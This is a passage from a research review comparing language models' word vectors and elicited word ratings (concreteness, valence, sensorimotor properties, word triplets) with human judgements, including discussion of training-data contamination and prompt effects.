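The model's forced choices agree with its vectors better than either fastText or BERT does, but the correlation is only 0.43, so they share about 18% of the variance. A modest correlation between a model's vectors and people's choices is therefore weak evidence that the model and the people understand the words differently. In the experiment with forty German nouns, word2vec's correlation with people's choices was 0.53, but this is not directly comparable with the 0.43, because the German nouns came from one cluster and the 0.43 averages over good and bad layers.

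Free association may do worse because models can answer with any word, so two cues often have few answers in common. In the forced choice, all cues share the same set of possible answers. The BERT baseline is also weak because it uses the last layer and a single fixed prompt.

The researchers then tried to predict the cosines between words they had left out of the fitting. FastText, BERT and the other models' vectors together explained 56.9% of the variance on average, and adding the model's own behaviour raised this only to 58.7%. Most of what can be learned about a model's vectors from its choices is therefore common to many models. The vectors matched the choices better when the researchers took them from a prompt about the word, such as a request for its meaning, than when they averaged over 50 sentences (about 0.45 against 0.35). In Tikhomirova and Wulff's regressions on human ratings,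 averaging over sentences worked best. The difference may arise because the forced-choice task, like the prompts, gives the model a word without a sentence around it.

These results are correlations, so they do not show that the vectors cause the answers. Kozlowski and Boutyline tested this by changing the vectors. They asked the model whether it associates a word such as *piano* more with *beautiful* or *ugly*, and compared the probabilities of the two answers. They then added an axis to the vectors of the word in the prompt:

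w′ = w + 0.33 |w| f

Here f is the axis scaled to length 1, so the change is always a third as long as the vector itself. Moving a word along one axis also shifted the model's answers on other scales, and more so when the cosine between the two axes was larger. For example, pushing *piano* towards *beautiful* should also make the model more likely to call it soft. These effects were much smaller in the large model, where even the answers on the intended scale moved less. The model's answers therefore depend partly on the same directions that agree with human ratings.

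### GPT-4o as a rater

Martínez and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate the concreteness of 62,889 multiword English expressions, such as *bird watcher*. The prompt explained the ends of the scale, gave three example words for each end, and asked for only a number. They sent each expression in a separate query. GPT-4o's weighted ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.81.

The researchers describe this as close to the maximum, because the reliability of the human ratings is about 0.84. If that is the usual kind of reliability, the noise ceiling is its square root, about 0.92, and GPT-4o's correlation is about 0.11 below it. The correlation was lower, at 0.56, for 486 common idioms, partly because nearly all of them are abstract, which leaves little variation to predict. People rated *a golden key can open any door* 1, and GPT-4o rated it 2.

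Martínez and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings of the valence (pleasantness) and arousal of single words with three collections of human ratings. The table shows their results beside those of Hollis and colleagues, who predicted ratings by regression from word2vec.

| | Warriner's ratings | Scott's ratings | Mohammad's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence: GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Valence: word2vec regression | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
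| Arousal: GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Arousal: word2vec regression | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

GPT-4o does better than the regression in every column except arousal on Scott's ratings, where they tie. For valence, it agrees with Scott's raters about as well as Warriner's raters do (0.92). The regression was trained on thousands of Warriner's ratings, whereas GPT-4o was given only six example words in its prompt. But the researchers used Warriner's ratings to choose among prompts, which may have slightly raised GPT-4o's scores on those ratings.

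GPT-4o's concreteness ratings correlate highly with people's, but they are more extreme and bunch around whole numbers. Martínez and colleagues therefore suggest using the order of the ratings instead of their values for some purposes.

### Touch, taste and movement

Valence and concreteness may be the easiest properties for a model that learns from text. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (*Nature Human Behaviour*). They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,400 English words on 18 properties, and compared the answers with two published collections of human ratings. Seven properties, including valence, arousal and concreteness, are not tied to a particular sense or action. Six measure how strongly people experience what a word refers to through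 a sense, such as touch or taste, and five measure how strongly they experience it through actions of a body part, such as the hand or foot.

Xu and colleagues correlated each run of a model with each rater, and the raters with each other. They then counted the cases where they found no evidence that a model agreed with a person less than another person did.

| Properties | Model matches a typical person | GPT-4 alone |
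|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or action | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

Agreement is clearly lower for the senses and lowest for movement. For each group of properties, the researchers also built a table of distances between words and used RSA to compare models with people. For the two GPT models, the match was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the first group, but 0.21 lower for movement. For Google's models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both the senses and movement.

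The standard of a typical person is easier to meet for properties on which people agree less. Suppose that two raters correlate at r, that each rater's answers are the true average plus unrelated noise, and that a model correlates with the true average at m. The model then correlates with one rater at m√r, which is at least r if m is at least √r. The model therefore needs a correlation of 0.8 with the true average when r = 0.64, but only 0.5 when r = 0.25. This helps explain why GPT-4 meets the standard for arousal although it correlates with the average ratings at 0.64, slightly lower than for actions of the hand and arm (0.66). A better measure would compare each model with the noise ceiling for each property.

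The models may also have had less information about movement than the human raters. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) leaves out the body-part ratings because the instructions for people included pictures of the body parts. Xu and colleagues instead described the pictures to the models in words. The lack of pictures probably explains little of the gap, since the names of the body parts are clear enough, but it puts the models at a disadvantage on exactly the properties where they did worst.

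Xu and colleagues suggest that text rarely describes movements and that people learn them through their bodies. They also found that GPT-4, which was trained on images as well as text, improved most over GPT-3.5 on properties that correlate with vision in human ratings. The strength of this correlation explained 70% of the variation in improvement across the 18 properties, but only 26% when they compared Gemini with PaLM. The analysis is only suggestive because GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and GPT-3.5 had more room to improve on concreteness, where it scored 0.71, than on valence, where it scored 0.90.

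A later study found the largest gaps on other properties. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026), 20 Mandarin speakers and five models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-v3, rated 766 words from spoken stories on ten properties. The researchers used the ratings to predict how closely listeners' brain activity followed the storyteller's. People and models differed most on animacy, emotion and socialness, and less on perception and movement. The two studies used different languages and models, and Hong and colleagues relied on brain recordings as well as ratings. Xu's main result may therefore not hold for newer models or for other ways of measuring agreement.

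### Could the models have seen the ratings?

Most collections of word ratings are freely available online, so a chat model may have been trained on them. It could then repeat the ratings it has seen without being able to rate a new word. There is good evidence that this happens with other psychological material. In a test of 21 models, *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found that models accurately recall the items of four widely used questionnaires and can score them. The study did not cover word ratings.

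GPT-4o does not seem to reproduce any one collection of ratings exactly. It matched Warriner's ratings less closely than the transformer trained directly on them, and its valence ratings agreed better with Scott's than with Warriner's. It could still have learned from several collections, which would give high correlations with all of them. The results of Xu and colleagues are also hard to explain by recall alone, because the models matched the sensory and movement ratings much less well than the others, even though all the ratings were equally easy to find online.

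Conde and colleagues describe better tests. The safest is to collect new human ratings, which cannot be in any existing model's training text. Researchers can also use fully open models, such as Pythia or OLMo, and search their training text for the ratings. For closed models, some methods can detect whether a particular text was used in training, but they can miss cases. Recall is less of a concern for vectors. A list of ratings in the training text could lead a model to answer "4.9" when asked about *table*, but it is hard to see how the list would move the vector of *table* towards that of *chair*.

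### Prompts and the spread among people

A different prompt can give different ratings. The effect was small in the tests by Martínez and colleagues, where reversing the order of the scale lowered the correlations by 0.01 to 0.02, but it can be larger. Conde and colleagues warn that ratings may depend on earlier words in the same query, and recommend a new query for every word. Xu and colleagues instead gave the models whole lists of words, as the human raters had received them, so the models' earlier answers may have influenced later ones. Ratings also depend on how the researcher collects the answers. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, found that the average of five random answers fitted human ratings better than the single most likely answer in all ten models they tested, by 0.032 on average.

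Prompt wording affects vectors as well as ratings. Short prompts changed the SimLex-999 scores of text embedding models by up to 0.29, so a researcher who reads vectors also has to choose a wording.

Average ratings also hide disagreement among people. An average of 5 on a nine-point scale can mean that all raters find a word neutral, or that half like it and half do not. In an example from Martínez and colleagues, GPT-4o gave middling valence ratings to expressions about sex, which men find more pleasant than women do. A model that predicts the average perfectly does not capture that difference, and neither does a regression from word2vec.

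Asking the same model repeatedly does not reproduce the spread of people's ratings. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025) ran GPT-4o twenty times for each set of ratings, as if it were twenty participants. For one set of pictures, GPT-4o's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.89 for valence and 0.81 for arousal, but its twenty ratings of each picture were closer together than people's. The results were similar for words.

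Different models do disagree with each other. Kriegmair and Wulff collected 74.9 million ratings from ten models with openly available weights, for over 100,000 words and 14 kinds of rating, and split each rating into parts:

rating = overall average + word + model + (model × word) + noise

The word term captures what the models' ratings have in common, and the model term captures, for example, a tendency to rate everything highly. The model × word term captures how a model's rating of a particular word differs from what the other two terms predict. It accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, from 4.8% for valence to 34% for how strongly people associate a word with men or women. The study did not test whether these differences between models resemble differences between people.

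The models' average correlations with human ratings were between 0.48 and 0.67, well below GPT-4o's 0.9 for valence. These averages include sensory ratings and other difficult properties, and the models were smaller than the leading commercial ones. GPT-4o's results for valence and concreteness are therefore a poor guide to how well models rate words in general.

### Autoregressive models on human triplets

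The claim that autoregressive models fit human judgements badly rests mostly on GPT-2. In the forty-noun experiment, Iaia and colleagues found that GPT-2's distances matched people's choices at only 0.14 and did not follow concreteness at all. The best evidence on newer models comes from a similar task. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 autoregressive models on 2,539 triplets of English words. People had judged which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, with at least 17 answers per triplet. The researchers fed each word in alone, subtracted the average vector in each layer, and took the word with the higher cosine to the third as the model's choice. They also asked the instruction-following versions the question directly. The table gives the share of triplets on which each model, at its best layer, agreed with the majority of people.

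| Model | Parameters | Vectors, before instruction training | Vectors, after instruction training | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Guessing would score 0.50, and a typical person agreed with the majority 82% of the time. Several models' vectors do as well as that person, including one with only 450 million parameters. A model could score higher, up to 1 if it always chose with the majority. Choosing the best layer after seeing the scores raises them slightly, probably by no more than 0.02 with so many triplets.

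Model size had no consistent effect on how well the vectors matched human judgements, but it greatly affected how well the answers did. The smallest models answered no better than chance, even though their vectors agreed with people on 80% of the triplets. A small model's poor answers are therefore weak evidence that it lacks knowledge of the words.

The vectors still have a bias. For *cat*, most people chose *meow* over *rat*, but the vectors of every model without instruction training predicted *rat*. For *dryer*, people chose *lint*, but the models' vectors predicted *dishwasher*. Linhardt and colleagues suggest that people sometimes judge by association where the vectors reflect kind, which is also how BERT's vectors differ from word2vec's. They caution that a few examples are not enough to establish this. The vectors were also poor at predicting which triplets people disagreed about,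 with correlations below 0.4.

These results mean that the claim about autoregressive models no longer holds in general. GPT-2's low scores are due more to how researchers read its vectors, and perhaps to the particular model, than to the training objective. Raw last-layer cosines from Llama or Mistral also do badly, as Mahajan and colleagues found, but centred vectors from a well-chosen layer agree with the majority about as often as a typical person does. We still don't know whether autoregressive models match human judgements better than static vectors do. Linhardt and colleagues compared their models with a baseline built from human ratings of sensory and motor experience, which scored 0.74, but not with word2vec, fastText or BERT.
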